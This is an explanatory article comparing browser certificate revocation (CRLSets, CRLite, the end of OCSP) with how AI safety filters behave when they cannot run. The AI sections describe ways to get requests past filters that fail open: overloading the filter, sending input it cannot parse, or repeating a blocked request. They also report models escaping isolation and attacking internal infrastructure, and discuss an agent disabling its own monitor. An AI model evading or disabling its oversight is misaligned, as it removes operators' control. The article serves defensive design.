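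None of this helps when a certificate has to stop working immediately. Nobody can bring forward the expiry date of a signed certificate, so even a six-day certificate can leave a thief most of a week to use it. In the Comodo case, browser makers would have had the same reason to send out emergency updates even if the nine fraudulent certificates had been due to expire in six days.

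## Can the browser hold the revocation list in advance?

A browser can hold revocation data in advance if its maker collects revocations from CAs and sends them to every copy of the browser. The browser then looks up each certificate in its own copy of the data, so it does not wait for a CA's server or reveal which site the user is visiting. Unlike a short lifetime, a pushed list can also stop a certificate days before it expires. For years, browser makers pushed only a small share of revocations because a complete list was too large. Since 2025, Firefox has used a compressed list that covers nearly all of them.

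### What an attacker has to block

Google announced Chrome's pushed revocation list in February 2012, in the ImperialViolet post that compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps. Chris Bailey and Kirk Hall of the CA AffirmTrust had proposed the idea to the CA/Browser Forum in April 2011. Before Chrome's list, browser makers handled emergencies by updating the whole browser, as they did after the Comodo attack. Chrome users had to restart the browser before such an update took effect, but the new list didn't require a restart.

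An attacker only needs to block an online check while intercepting the user's connection, but would have to block every update to a pushed list from the moment of revocation until the attack. Suppose a CA revokes a stolen certificate on Monday and the thief uses it on a café's Wi-Fi network on Thursday. By then the user's laptop has probably downloaded the new list at home or at work, so the browser would reject the certificate even if the thief blocked updates in the café.

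If the browser tries to update n times between the revocation's appearance in the list and the attack, and each attempt fails independently with probability q, then

P(attack stopped) = 1 − qⁿ

If the browser tries to download the list twice a day and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, it has a 99% chance of holding the revocation after one day and a 99.99% chance after two. This calculation assumes that most failures are accidents that happen before the attacker arrives. It doesn't hold if the attacker controls the user's connection the whole time, as a government might, or if the computer rarely goes online.

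### CRLSets and OneCRL

Google calls Chrome's list a CRLSet. The list's main purpose is to block certificates quickly in an emergency, according to Chrome's documentation (The Chromium Projects, *CRLSets*). It also includes some ordinary revocations, which Google finds by downloading the CAs' CRLs.

Every Chrome user downloads the list, so Google wanted to keep it small and had to choose which revocations to include. In 2012, Langley planned to leave out administrative revocations, which he said were the vast majority, and invited CAs to submit their CRLs. Google would prefer CRLs that covered EV certificates or gave a reason for each revocation. Few CAs supplied usable reasons. By 2014, Langley was writing on ImperialViolet that the CRLSet was incomplete and too small to handle large numbers of revocations, but still better than a soft-fail check.

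Mozilla introduced its own list, OneCRL, in 2015 and limited it to intermediate certificates. CAs have relatively few of these, and a stolen intermediate key is especially dangerous, so even a short list removes a serious risk. OneCRL does not protect against a key stolen from an ordinary website.

The paper *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) compared both lists with the total number of revocations. In January 2017, the CRLSet had 14,436 entries and OneCRL had 357. The paper found 12.7 million revoked certificates that had not yet expired.

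*How Do Browsers Handle Revoked SSL/TLS Certificates?* describes a small test from around 2020 that showed the effect of these gaps. The CA SSL.com set up four websites with revoked certificates. Firefox opened all four when OCSP was off, because OneCRL did not cover them. Chrome opened two on Windows but none on a Mac. A public database showed none of the four certificates in the CRLSet, so Chrome must have detected the revocations in another way, possibly through the operating system.

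Apple sends its devices a compact list of revocations but uses it only to decide which certificates to check. If a certificate appears to be on the list, Safari queries the CA's responder for confirmation. Insufficient Coffee (2022) reported that this query was soft-fail, so if an on-path attacker blocked it, Safari would accept the certificate despite the match.

### Langley's estimate for a complete list

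In April 2014, Langley estimated on ImperialViolet how large a complete CRLSet would be. He collected CRL addresses from half of a public certificate log, added those Google already used, and downloaded 2,164 files. They contained 4.2 million revocations, which would take 39 MB in a CRLSet. He called the result a ballpark figure because he had skipped some files his program could not read.

Langley then allowed for five years of growth. With the number of websites rising by 37% a year, he expected revocations to double a couple of times. He added another doubling because CAs would probably revoke more certificates once revocation worked. He believed that Symantec, then a large CA, had tried selling five-year certificates one year at a time, revoking them if customers did not renew. Three doublings gave about 35 million revocations and 300 MB of data, which every user would have to download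 and keep up to date.

He doubted that revocation justified using this much storage and data, especially on phones, where both were more expensive. The same resources could go toward delivering Google's list of dangerous websites to phones, or toward other protections. He mentioned that a probabilistic data structure might shrink the revocation list, but it would sometimes flag good certificates as revoked.

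His growth forecast was about right at first. An eightfold rise over five years implies about 13 million revocations by January 2017, close to the 12.7 million that Larisch and colleagues found, although the two counts used different methods. The number later fell, and Mozilla put it at about four million in August 2025. Shorter certificate lifetimes probably explain part of the fall.

### How CRLite gives exact answers

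CRLite avoids the mistaken matches that worried Langley by using Certificate Transparency, the public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. The logs give Mozilla a nearly complete set of the certificates a browser might encounter. Ristić (2025) notes in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* that nobody could compile a complete list of CRLs before the logs came into wide use in April 2018.

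In a 2018 presentation to the CA/Browser Forum, Mozilla said it would build the data by collecting certificates from the logs, downloading the CRLs that covered them, and encoding the results in a series of Bloom filters.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a certificate, a program calculates several hashes of it, which give positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a certificate, the program checks whether the bits at its positions are all 1. A certificate in the filter always matches, but one that was never added can also match if other entries happen to have set the same bits. In a browser, such a false positive would block a good website.

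With an ordinary Bloom filter, nobody knows in advance which certificates will produce false positives. CRLite can find them by testing every certificate in the logs. Suppose CAs have revoked 10 certificates, another 1,000 are valid, and each filter has a false-positive rate of 1%.

1. Mozilla puts the 10 revoked certificates in the first filter.
2. It looks up the 1,000 valid certificates in that filter, and about 10 of them match by mistake.
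3. It puts those 10 valid certificates in a second filter.
4. It looks up the 10 revoked certificates in the second filter. There is about a 90% chance that none of them matches. If one does, Mozilla adds it to a third filter, and continues in this way until no mistakes remain.

If two filters are enough, the browser interprets the results as follows.

| First filter | Second filter | Meaning | Certificates in the example |
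|---|---|---|---|
| No match | Not consulted | Valid | About 990 |
| Match | Match | Valid | About 10 |
| Match | No match | Revoked | 10 |

In theory, a Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1% needs about 9.6 bits per entry, so the two filters together need about 192 bits. Larisch and colleagues measured 110 bits per revocation in a CRLSet. At that rate, a plain list of the 10 revoked certificates would take 1,100 bits. They also calculated which false-positive rates minimized the total size of the series of filters. Their prototype needed a first download of 10 MB, less than one byte per revocation, and daily updates averaging 580 kB.

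The answers are exact only for certificates that Mozilla included when it built the filters. In the example, a new valid certificate would have about a 1% chance of matching the first filter. If it did, it would almost certainly not match the second, and the browser would treat it as revoked. A new certificate that a CA had already revoked would usually look valid. The browser therefore has to check that the filters cover a certificate before relying on the answer. Certificates normally come with signed timestamps from the logs, which the browser can compare with the period the filters cover.

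### Clubcards

Mozilla's *Introducing CRLite* (2020) reported that CRLite could compress 300 MB of revocation data into 1 MB. Mozilla had been testing it in Firefox Nightly since December 2019. *Enabled CRLite in Nightly* (Jones, 2020) reported that by November 2020, Nightly skipped the OCSP query whenever CRLite could supply the answer. Mozilla later extended the trial to 1% of ordinary Firefox users, but found that the design used too much bandwidth to deploy to everyone.

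Mozilla solved this with a new data structure, the Clubcard, which it presented in a 2025 paper and describes as a "partitioned two-level cascade of Ribbon filters." A Ribbon filter does the same job as a Bloom filter in less space. It stores the solution to a system of equations, to which each certificate contributes its own equations, and needs little more than 6.6 bits per entry for a false-positive rate of 1%.

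The cryptographer Mike Hamburg presented the two-level design in 2022. The first filter still matches every revoked certificate and a few valid ones. The second stores one bit for each match, recording whether the CA has revoked that certificate. These bits are correct for every match, so the design needs no third filter. In the example, the first filter would need about 66 bits for the 10 revoked certificates, and the second would need 20 bits for the 20 matches. The total is about 86 bits, compared with 192 for the Bloom filters, although real filters have some overhead.

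Mozilla added the partitioning, which divides certificates into groups and encodes each group separately. It saves space when some groups have a much higher proportion of revoked certificates than others. If CAs have revoked a fraction f of N certificates, in no particular pattern, then an exact encoding needs on average at least about

N × [−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)] bits

For the example's 1,010 certificates, this minimum is 81 bits, so the two-level design is close to it. Suppose one CA has revoked one of its 1,000 certificates and another has revoked 100 of its 1,000. Encoded separately, the two lists need at least 11 and 469 bits, or 480 in total. If Mozilla treated the 2,000 certificates as one group, the minimum would be 577 bits. Partitioning can therefore save about 17% here, minus the small amount of data needed to describe the groups.

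### Firefox's results

Mozilla enabled CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, released in April 2025. Ristić suggested that Let's Encrypt's plan to close its OCSP service might have prompted Mozilla to finish the work. According to Schanck's *Enable CRLite on mobile*, Firefox for Android followed in version 145. A phone browser now holds the kind of list that Langley had thought would use too many resources.

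Mozilla compared CRLite with Chrome's list in August 2025.

| | CRLite in Firefox | CRLSet in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Revocations included | All of about 4 million | About 35,000 |
| Size | 300 kB a day on average | 600 kB for the list |
| Updates | Every 12 hours | Daily |

Firefox downloads a full 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and receives only the changes in between. The CAs' original CRLs total 300 MB across about 3,000 files.

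Page loading also became faster. The median handshake time fell 29%, from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds, as the share of revocation checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%. Mozilla compared different dates rather than randomly chosen groups of users, so other changes may have contributed. But in an earlier Nightly trial that compared the two methods directly, CRLite was faster than OCSP nearly 99% of the time.

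Mozilla's comparison of its own system with Chrome's slightly favors Firefox. Its claim that CRLite uses half as much bandwidth assumes that Chrome downloads the whole CRLSet every day, and by "all" revocations it means all those for certificates in the public logs. Neither point much reduces the difference in coverage, which is more than a hundredfold.

Mozilla argues for a complete list mainly on the grounds that nobody can reliably tell which revocations matter. About half have no reason code, and Mozilla thinks some certificate owners may have left the reason out to avoid drawing attention to a security problem. Mozilla's *The End-to-End Design of CRLite* (2020) had already listed avoiding such judgements as an advantage.

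### Chrome's position

Google has expanded Chrome's list but still selects what goes into it. Chrome Security's *Chrome Root Program* (2024) announced that CRLSets now included website certificates that CAs had revoked with either of two reason codes. One code means that somebody may have obtained the private key, and the other broadly covers customers who broke the CA's rules. Google planned to study adding more codes. A certificate whose key was stolen is still left off the list if its owner gives no reason for revoking it and Google does not add it some other way.

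Outsiders cannot easily check how Google chooses what to include in a CRLSet, because the code that Chrome uses to read one is public but the process for generating it is not. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), published by the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports only 1,081 revoked certificates in the list, far below Mozilla's 35,000. That count may be out of date, since the same article puts Let's Encrypt's total at 1,062 revoked certificates but reproduces one part of Let's Encrypt's CRL from April 2026 that has 1,562 entries. Mozilla's figure is probably the better guide, and even that is only about 1% of all revocations.

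The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, updated in February 2026, includes no plan to push a complete revocation list to browsers. It lists the shorter certificate lifetimes as an achievement, and its largest new project is a compact certificate designed to withstand quantum computers. Google therefore seems to be relying on expiry for most stolen keys and on CRLSets for emergencies. Certificates can last up to 200 days, so a thief can still use an unlisted one in Chrome for months. Langley's objection to the size of a complete list is weaker now that Firefox delivers one to phones.

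### How OCSP came to an end

Pushed lists let browser makers abandon OCSP, and the main reason they gave for doing so was privacy. The Chrome Root Program's *SC-63*, which argued for making OCSP optional, warned that a CA's records of OCSP queries could expose people's browsing history through a data breach or a court order. It also cited frequent faults in responders and the disproportionate cost of running them reliably for the whole web. Stapling would have avoided the privacy problem, but only about 8% of connections in a test version of Firefox included a stapled response in early 2023.

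The rule change passed in July 2023. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) records that 28 CAs voted in favour and one, Certinomis, voted against, while Google, Mozilla and Apple all supported it. CAs now had to publish complete CRLs, whole or in parts, and issue an updated one within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Browser makers could also use these CRLs to build their own lists.

Some participants worried about software other than browsers. Thayer (2023), in *Discussion Period Begins*, accepted that OCSP was unreliable but pointed out that the volume of queries showed many programs still used it. He also warned that a CA could split its CRLs into parts so small that each identified a single website. A program that downloaded one of these parts would then reveal which site the user was visiting, much as an OCSP query had.

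Let's Encrypt announced in July 2024 that it intended to end its OCSP service, when Microsoft was the only operator of a major trusted-CA programme that still required OCSP. In *Intent to End OCSP Service*, Let's Encrypt explained that even a CA that deliberately kept no records of OCSP queries could be forced by law to collect them. It added that most OCSP software failed open, so losing the responder would not break users' systems. Soft-fail made the closure less likely to cause outages, but it also meant that people whose programs relied on OCSP could lose their revocation check without noticing.

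Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year, according to Aas's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. The CA had stopped putting responder addresses in new certificates more than 90 days before the shutdown, so every certificate that contained one had expired.

Google's CA, Google Trust Services, moved more slowly. In its *April 2025* notice, it said it would stop including OCSP addresses in most certificates in the second half of the year. Signing responses used much of its capacity, which could delay replacement certificates during a mass revocation. Some customers asked for more time, and it postponed the removal to 1 May 2026 in its *October 2025* notice. On 15 April 2026, a fault disrupted its responders for 82 minutes, according to its report *Incident affecting OCSP* (2026).

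Mozilla planned to disable OCSP from Firefox 142 for domain-validated certificates, for which the CA checks only who controls the website's name. The change would end most online revocation checks in the last major browser that had tried to make them for every site.

### Delays, stale lists and new certificates

A revocation can still take up to 60 hours to reach Firefox, plus the time Mozilla needs to collect and encode it. A CA has 24 hours to revoke the certificate for a stolen key and another 24 to publish the updated CRL, and Firefox checks for new data every 12 hours. This is an improvement on saved OCSP responses, which can delay a revocation by up to eleven days. APNIC is unimpressed by such improvements and calls revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world", because attackers can now break in and copy data within hours.

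A browser can also have an old list or none. In its 2020 trial, Mozilla recorded a separate result for connections where the filter had not arrived or was too old to use, and found more download failures than it had expected. A computer that never connects to the internet gets a new CRLSet only when somebody installs a new version of the browser, according to text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022).

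The 2020 trial also recorded separate results for certificates newer than the filter and for those from CAs that CRLite did not cover. The filter gave a usable answer for just over 54% of connections. Coverage has since improved, and CRLite handled about 80% of Firefox's revocation checks during the 2025 rollout. New certificates remain the hardest case, because an attacker who obtains one by fraud may use it before Mozilla can include it in the filter.

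In 2022, Firefox queried the responder whenever CRLite had no answer, and accepted the certificate if that query failed too. Now that Firefox no longer uses OCSP for most sites, it accepts an otherwise valid certificate that its filters do not cover. Firefox therefore still fails open when its list is stale or missing. Unlike with an online check, an attacker can seldom cause this failure at the moment of the attack.

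Larisch and colleagues argued that a complete list would let browsers fail closed, because they would already have the data when a network fault or an attack occurred. The case for hard-fail is much stronger here than it was with OCSP, because a short outage would not affect a browser with a recent list. But a newly installed browser, or one on a laptop switched off for two months, would have to refuse every website until it downloaded the data. Captive portals would also be a problem, because such a browser might have to open the sign-in page before it could download anything.

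### Programs outside the browser

Many programs that use HTTPS have no pushed list to check. On Linux, most software outside browsers, including the tools that download files and install updates, ignores revocation, according to *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* (2025). Linux lacks the shared revocation-checking service that Windows and macOS provide, so each program has to do its own checking. Ochtman, in *Upki*, warns that these programs can stay vulnerable to a stolen or fraudulent certificate for months after the theft or fraud is discovered.

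Ochtman helps develop upki, which makes Mozilla's CRLite data available to other programs. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, funds the project. A background task downloads the data every two hours, and programs consult the local copy through OpenSSL or another encryption library. Programs that disable or replace OpenSSL's normal certificate checks will need changes of their own.

The software was still experimental in July 2026, when Canonical offered it for testing and aimed to include it by default in Ubuntu 26.10. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026) notes that one of the software's components now has configurable policies for missing data, certificates that the data does not cover, and certificates without log timestamps. Developers who use that component will have to decide whether to accept or reject the certificate in each case.

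## What do AI safety filters do when they cannot run?

When a safety filter cannot run, some AI systems let the request through unchecked, others block it, and some ask a person to decide. The content filters in Microsoft's and Google's cloud AI services let the request through, as does a safety library from OpenAI unless the developer changes a setting. Several smaller tools block the request by default. Some systems return the same result when a check could not run as when it found nothing wrong.

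### Where a filter sits

OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to its Guardrails library, describes three stages at which developers can run filters, in any combination. A preflight check runs before the prompt reaches the AI model, for example to mask personal details. An input check runs at the same time as the model, which shortens the user's wait. An output check examines the model's answer.

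AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, need checks in more places. In June 2026, Microsoft's Foundry platform supported checks at four points: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview. Checking the call can stop an agent before it deletes a file or sends an email, and checking the response can catch malicious instructions hidden in a document the agent has just opened.

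Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes 50 tool calls, with a check on each call and each response, needs 102 checks including the input and the output. They would add between five and ten seconds. If each check independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails during the task is

1 − 0.999¹⁰² ≈ 9.7%

A filter that almost never fails on a single question could still leave a step unchecked in about one in ten long tasks if it fails open, or interrupt those tasks if it fails closed.

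When an application shows text to the user as the model writes it, Microsoft's service by default holds back each chunk until the filter has checked it, according to the company's *Content streaming*. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which shows the text immediately and checks it afterwards. The warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so the user may have read a paragraph or two by then. The service reports how far the check has progressed, so the application can tell checked text from unchecked text.

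### How a filter fails to return a verdict

A filter can return a wrong verdict, but the choice between fail-open and fail-closed concerns checks that return none. This can happen in several ways:

- **Outage:** the filter is down, or the application cannot reach it.
- **Timeout:** the filter is working but does not finish in time.
- **Misconfiguration:** the settings refer to a model or a set of rules that does not exist.
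- **Unreadable answer:** the filter is itself a language model, and its reply contains no recognisable verdict.

Sometimes the software never attempts the check, so no failure policy applies. On Foundry, a guardrail is a named set of checks, and one assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the agent's guardrail doesn't check tool calls, harmful content can pass through them without an error. Google's screening service has a similar gap because its built-in connection to Google's AI platform doesn't support prompts that contain documents.

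### Cloud filters that let the request through

The content filter in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering," according to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same behaviour in October 2024.

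In the documented example, the server returns the model's text with status 200, the standard web code for success. It adds an error object with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered." Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An application fails open unless its developer has written code to check for the object and withhold the text.

Google's equivalent is Model Armor, a service that screens prompts before they reach a Gemini model and answers before they reach the application. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues when Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error, or is not available in the region. Google Cloud warns that this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses."

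Both companies are stricter about configuration errors. On Google's platform, a request fails if its Model Armor template, a saved set of screening rules, does not exist in the region handling the request. Microsoft returns an error if a request names a guardrail that does not exist. The difference makes sense because an outage usually ends without any action by the customer, whereas a wrong name would disable the filter until somebody corrected it.

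A second filter can reduce the effect of an outage. Google's platform has its own safety filters, and a customer can run them alongside a project-wide Model Armor policy. If Model Armor fails, the built-in filters should still check the request. But if the customer selects a Model Armor template for an individual request, the platform ignores its built-in filters. An outage could then leave the request unfiltered, protected only by the model's training.

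### OpenAI's "fail-safe" mode

OpenAI's Guardrails library adds checks to the software that developers use to send requests to a model. When a check finds a violation, it triggers a "tripwire". If a check fails to run, the library by default continues and returns `tripwire_triggered=False`. Developers can turn on a strict setting that instead raises an exception, an error that interrupts the program unless their code handles it.

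OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of an execution failure, so the default covers configuration mistakes as well as outages. A developer who mistypes the name of the checking model could run an application for weeks without a working check, and the tripwire results would look the same as if no user had broken the rules.

A check that fails to run can also affect later turns of a conversation. Applications usually send the model the whole conversation at every turn, so OpenAI recommends adding a user's message to the history only after the guardrails pass. Its sample code treats a message as having passed if no exception is raised. In the default mode, a check that fails to run raises no exception either, so the code would keep the message and send it again with every later turn.

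OpenAI calls the continuing mode "fail-safe" and the strict one "fail-secure". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean almost the opposite, that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. OpenAI's terms match those used for electric door locks. A fail-safe lock unlocks when the power fails, so that people can get out, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. For an AI filter, "safe" could mean keeping the application running or keeping harmful content from users, and a developer skimming the settings could easily assume the second. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" are clearer because they describe what happens to the request.

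### Tools that block by default

Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents a small wrapper program that lets developers use OpenAI's openly available safety model of the same name. The developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about a piece of text before ending its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The wrapper turns these words into `valid=False` or `valid=True`. If it finds neither word, it returns `valid=False` and adds the marker `parse_failure`. The documented rule covers only unreadable answers, not cases where the model is too slow or fails to load.

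A plugin for Prisma AIRS, a security scanning service from Palo Alto Networks, applies the same policy to more kinds of failure. According to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, it fails closed by default after a service error, a timeout or a network fault. What it blocks depends on where the scan failed:

| Point of failure | What the plugin does by default |
|---|---|
| Saving the user's message | Keeps the message out of the conversation history |
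| Before the agent starts | Records a block and warns the agent to be extremely cautious |
| Before a tool call | Blocks the call and gives the failed scan as the reason |
| Sending the answer | Replaces the answer with an apology |

The block recorded before the agent starts has the category "scan-failure", and all its threat-detection fields are false. Other parts of the plugin can read this record, and one responds by blocking sensitive tools and tools that write or edit files, so the agent may still be able to use less risky ones. If a developer chooses fail-open instead, the agent starts without any warning.

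The plugin also has modes in which a scan runs only if the AI model requests it. cdot65 does not allow these modes to be combined with fail-closed, because if the model skips a scan during an outage, no scan fails and nothing triggers the block. A fail-closed policy therefore requires the software to start every scan automatically.

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many companies, can also call Google's Model Armor. By default, LiteLLM stops the request if Model Armor returns an error, whereas Google's own platform continues. Whether the filter fails open or closed therefore depends on the software that calls it.

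### Asking a person instead

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can fall back on human approval. In its auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that if auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session starts in Manual mode, where the user has to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. This also happens when Anthropic has temporarily switched auto mode off on its servers.

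The reviewing model can also become unavailable during a session. The user then sees a separate message from Anthropic saying that auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of an action. This marks the action's status as unknown, whereas a fail-open design would treat the action as approved.

Claude Code can run unattended with nearly all its permission checks switched off. A few actions still need human approval. Because nobody is there to give it, Claude Code denies those actions, so the fallback becomes fail-closed.

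### What the laboratories disclose about their own filters

The default in OpenAI's Guardrails library applies to applications that developers build with it, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI runs the filters on ChatGPT or its most capable models. The Azure and Google pages are more informative about live systems because they describe services that Microsoft and Google operate themselves.

Anthropic has disclosed that it can run several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm. In a May 2025 safeguards plan, it combined real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones to look for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An offline classifier might flag a harmful exchange that the real-time one missed, but the user would already have the answer.

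Anthropic also tells developers how to handle a blocked request. According to its guide for Claude Fable 5, the server returns status 200 with a stop reason of "refusal". For the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggested that applications detect the block, retry with an older model and keep a record. This advice covers only requests blocked by a working filter. It doesn't explain what Anthropic's service does with a request when the filter is down, and developers cannot infer this from the behaviour of Claude Code, which is a separate product with its own checks.

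### Telling "not checked" from "no violation"

To respond sensibly when a safeguard does not run, an application needs a "not checked" result that is distinct from "checked and allowed". The designs above differ considerably on this point.

| System | No violation found | Violation found | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, check on the answer | Status 200, no error object | Status 200, `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | Status 200, error code `content_filter_error` |
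| OpenAI's Guardrails library, default mode | `tripwire_triggered=False` | `tripwire_triggered=True` | `tripwire_triggered=False` |
| Model Armor on Google's platform, check on the prompt | No block signal | `blockReason` is `MODEL_ARMOR` | No block signal |
| Mozilla.ai's wrapper | `valid=True` | `valid=False` | `valid=False` and `parse_failure=True` |

Azure OpenAI and OpenAI's library both continue by default when a check fails, but Azure returns an error code that lets the application decide how to respond. A homework helper for children could withhold the answer and try again, while a company's internal search tool could show it and log the failure. OpenAI's library gives the same tripwire value for a failed check as for a clean result, so an application that reads only that value cannot distinguish them, though the library may record the error elsewhere.

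Google's response has the same ambiguity. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes testing software for AI applications, warns that a normal answer with no block signal does not prove that screening ran. It recommends turning on Google's logging service and counting skipped or failed checks separately from clean ones.

Mozilla.ai's wrapper returns the same main value for violations and unreadable answers, so a simple application will block in both cases. An extra marker distinguishes the two. Without it, a fault in the filter would look like a sudden rise in harmful content, and an innocent user might get a warning for breaking the rules.

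Even an explicit not-checked result is useful only if the application reads the field that contains it. In January 2024, a developer posted a response from Azure in *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. The response had an error in the field `content_filter_result`, while a separate field with an added "s", `content_filter_results`, was empty. Code that read only the second field would have missed the error. Microsoft's documentation still showed the error in the singular field in November 2025, but the April 2026 version shows it in the plural one. The posted response contained no text, so it is not an example of harmful content reaching a user.

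Missing failure records also distort an operator's statistics. Suppose that an application handles 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them break the rules, and the filter catches every violation it checks. If the filter fails for a tenth of the requests and the application lets them through, it blocks about 900 requests instead of 1,000. More generally, if a fraction v of requests break the rules and a fraction u go unchecked at random, then

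apparent violation rate = v × (1 − u)

In the example, recording the 10,000 failed checks as clean lowers the apparent violation rate from 1% to 0.9%. The operator would see only a slight drop in violations, and a complete outage would look like a day without any. If the system instead recorded those requests as not checked, the operator would see 900 violations among 90,000 checked requests, which gives the correct rate of 1%. The operator would also have a list of the unchecked requests and could run the filter on them once it was working again.

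## How far does the browser case apply to AI safety filters?

The browser case applies to an AI filter to the extent that the person or program it checks can make it fail. Soft-fail was weak because an attacker who could intercept a user's connection could usually block the revocation check too. A filter that fails open has the same weakness if an agent can interfere with its own monitoring, and may have it if a user can overload or confuse the filter. Failing open does much less harm if the filter fails only by accident.

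The companies that run these filters describe how the filters behave but do not compare them with revocation checks. The comparisons with browsers are therefore inferences from how the two systems work. Facts about particular filters come from the sources named with them.

### A random outage

A chatbot user's prompt goes to the company's servers, which normally pass it to the filter over a network the user cannot interfere with. In this respect the filter resembles the revocation check on an emailed program, where ImperialViolet describes soft-fail as worthwhile because the attacker usually could not block the check. If a faulty update takes the filter down for ten minutes, harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to go unchecked.

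A user could still notice the outage and exploit it. An application needs to know that a check did not run, but telling its users also tells a malicious one when to try. A user could instead repeat a blocked request until it goes unchecked. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of that, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and an operator can notice the repetition and suspend the account. A CA had no comparable way to stop an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi network.

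### A user who can affect the filter

Heavy traffic can make a filter fail while the model behind it keeps working. Pan's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a blog post for software engineers, argues that companies usually give the filter only a fraction of the model's computing capacity, so the filter overloads first. The post gives no measurements, and large providers may well reserve more. Microsoft's cloud service completes a request unfiltered if the filter is too slow. Under that policy, an overload would have much the same effect as a blocked revocation check. Anyone who could cause the overload, or who sent requests during a busy hour, could get requests through unfiltered.

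Users also choose what the filter reads. Some inputs may be too long for it or in a format it does not support, and others may cause a filter built on a language model to give an answer the system cannot parse. If the system fails open in these cases, users have some control over whether the check happens.

An operator can reduce this control in ways that browser makers could not. It can limit how many requests each customer sends, reserve separate capacity for the filter, and restrict what the filter reads. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Code sends an action to its classifier, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot manipulate the classifier directly.

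### An agent that can reach its monitor

The closest match to an on-path attacker is an agent with access to the systems that monitor it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models undergoing cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. The incident shows that an agent can reach systems its operator meant to keep it out of, but it does not show a production filter failing open, because OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI advises organisations to assume that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself".

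Without intending any harm, an agent told to free memory on a server might shut down the monitoring program by mistake. Under a fail-open policy, its later actions would then go ahead unchecked.

Failing closed stops an agent only if the agent cannot disable the software that blocks its actions. The on-path attacker controlled the network but not the user's browser, so a hard-fail browser could still refuse the connection. An agent with full control of the computer that enforces its permissions is more like an attacker who has taken over the browser, and could bypass both soft-fail and hard-fail policies. The blocking software therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot change.

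Anthropic uses the classifier to protect part of this machinery. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's interface, which it treats as an attempt by Claude to change its own permissions or oversight. It also blocks Claude from writing to its session records. These rules help only while the classifier is running, so they depend on what Claude Code does when the classifier returns no verdict.

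### The same uptime with different results

A filter's average uptime can be misleading. Suppose a filter is available 99.9% of the time and catches every harmful request it checks. An application receives a million requests a month, spread evenly, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The filter is down for about 43 minutes that month, so 1,000 of the million requests go unchecked.

| Invented example | Failures occur at random | Every failure coincides with misuse |
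|---|---|---|
| Filter availability | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests let through if the filter fails open | About 1 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests refused if it fails closed | About 999 | 0 |

The filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests if its failures are random, but none if they coincide with misuse. A monthly uptime report would be identical in both cases. As with revocation checking, the protection depends on how often the check completes during an attempt at misuse.

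The figures in the last column are an extreme, since an attacker would rarely time every request perfectly. But uptime does little to rule it out. If a fraction m of requests are harmful and a fraction u go unchecked, then

share of harmful requests that go unchecked ≤ u / m

and the limit is 100% if u is greater than m. In the example, m is 0.1%. Raising the filter's availability to 99.99% would guarantee that at least 90% of harmful requests were checked, however they were timed, and 99.999% would guarantee 99%. For a kind of misuse that makes up only one request in a million, even 99.999% availability guarantees nothing.

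The operator can test whether failures are random by saving the unchecked requests and running the filter on them later. If failures are random, about one in 1,000 of those requests will be harmful, the same as in the rest of the traffic. A much higher rate would suggest that somebody was causing the failures or exploiting them. CAs could not run this test, because a blocked OCSP query left nothing in their logs.

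### Several filters behind one service

A second filter helps less if it depends on the same service as the first. Suppose two filters are each unavailable for 0.1% of requests, and either would catch any harmful request when available. If they fail independently, both will be unavailable for about one request in a million. If they run on a shared service and fail only when it does, both will be unavailable for 1,000 requests in a million, and the second filter will give no extra protection during an outage.

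Microsoft's content filter combines several classifiers, including optional ones for jailbreaks and copyrighted text. Its documented error message applies to the whole answer, which suggests that an outage can disable all these checks at once. Microsoft also monitors its service for signs of misuse, but this may identify an abusive customer only after the answer has been sent.

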